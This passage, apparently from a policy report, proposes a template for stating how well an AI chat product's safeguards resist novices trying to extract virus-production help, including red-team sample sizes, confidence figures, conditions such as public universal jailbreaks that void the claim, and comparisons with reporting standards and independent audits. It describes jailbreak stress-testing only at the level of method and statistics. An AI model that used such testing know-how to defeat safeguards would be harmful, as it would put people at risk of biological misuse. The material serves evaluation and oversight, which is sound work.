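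| Access tier | Public chat product, excluding verified researchers and business customers |
| Hazard category | Laboratory production of viruses on a stated list, excluding toxins and chemicals |
| Adversary | A person without biology training who spends up to 40 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and may use public jailbreaks |
| Failure | Useful answers to at least 15 of 20 set questions before a ban |
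| Period | 90 days from release |
| Bound | At most 3% of such people succeed |
| Confidence | 95% for chance variation in the test, and 90% that the assumptions hold |
| Evidence | 100 people who matched the description tried, and none succeeded |
| Cost to honest users | The system refuses at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations |
| Conditions that void the claim | A new model, filter or threshold; a public universal jailbreak; theft of the model; a filter outage of more than an hour |

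The bound of 3% follows from 100 independent trials with no successes. The test would take up to 4,000 hours, roughly the scale of Anthropic's first red-team campaign. Lowering the bound to 0.3% would take about 1,000 people. Testing skilled people would help if the developer wants the claim to cover skilled attackers too. An expert's failure is also stronger evidence about novices than a novice's failure is.

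One confidence figure covers the possibility that chance made the result look too good, and the other that the testers don't resemble real attackers. If readers treat both figures as probabilities, the chance of at least one of these errors could be as high as 15%. A developer that reported only the 95% figure would leave out the larger source of doubt.

Recall isn't part of the bound, but measuring it can help show when the claim is no longer valid. Repeating a labelled test after every update takes little time, and a drop in recall would be a good reason to suspend the claim until testers had attacked the new version. Unchanged recall would not be enough to renew the claim, because a new version could do just as well on the old examples and still have a new weakness.

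The system and access tier need the same care. In late September, OpenAI (2026) updated the GPT-6 Astra card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A bound from tests of the chat product would not automatically cover an agent that can work on a task for days, even though both use the same model.

### Reporting standards and outside audits

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has proposed a common way to report on safeguards. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, and the template covers some of them.

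| GovAI's recommendations | How the template compares |
|---|---|
| 1–2: report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, with false-positive rates, and show how easily people can bypass safeguards and how the model performs when they do | Includes the type of risk, false alarms and resistance to attack, but does not require a shared benchmark |
| 3: report on each major deployment separately | Requires a separate claim for each access tier |
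| 4–5: explain how safeguards will become stronger as models provide more uplift, and how new findings change the assessment | Lists what voids the claim, but not what the developer must do next |
| 6–7: give vetted researchers access, with extra oversight if safeguards are looser | Excludes these users, who need their own claim |

A developer should add the shared benchmark, because a bound from private questions can't be compared with another company's. SecureBio's BioTIER could serve as that benchmark for biology, but not yet for chemistry. The template adds a numerical limit and a confidence level to the requirements in GovAI's summary. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into one rating for each type of attacker. These ratings would be easier to use than a table, but they could hide a weak result for one product or hazard.

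In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of what a model can do, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides a three-page template and examples of good reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included useful details that the others left out.

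A report that follows STREAM helps readers judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, which affects how much a missed answer might help. The template instead concerns how many people can get such answers.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) also separates tests of ability, tests of safeguards and uplift studies, and cautions that none of them directly measures biological risk. The group, which includes evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, plans a shared reporting template with a field for the decision that a result should inform. The claim above would be more useful if it also named that decision, because a 3% bound might justify releasing one model but not a more capable one.

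Better reporting still leaves readers dependent on what the developer chooses to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors get secure access to private information, including company records and staff. To check the claim in the template, auditors would need to see the test questions and how experts graded the answers. They would also need the results of every red-team round, including those before the published one, and the developer's rule for deciding when to stop.

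Auditors should also compare the tested settings with those of each product in use and examine records of filter outages. They would need to know when each known jailbreak was first used, discovered and fixed. They should also have experts read a random sample of released conversations, and find out which conversations the developer didn't keep.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It gives auditors more access to private information, so they rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.
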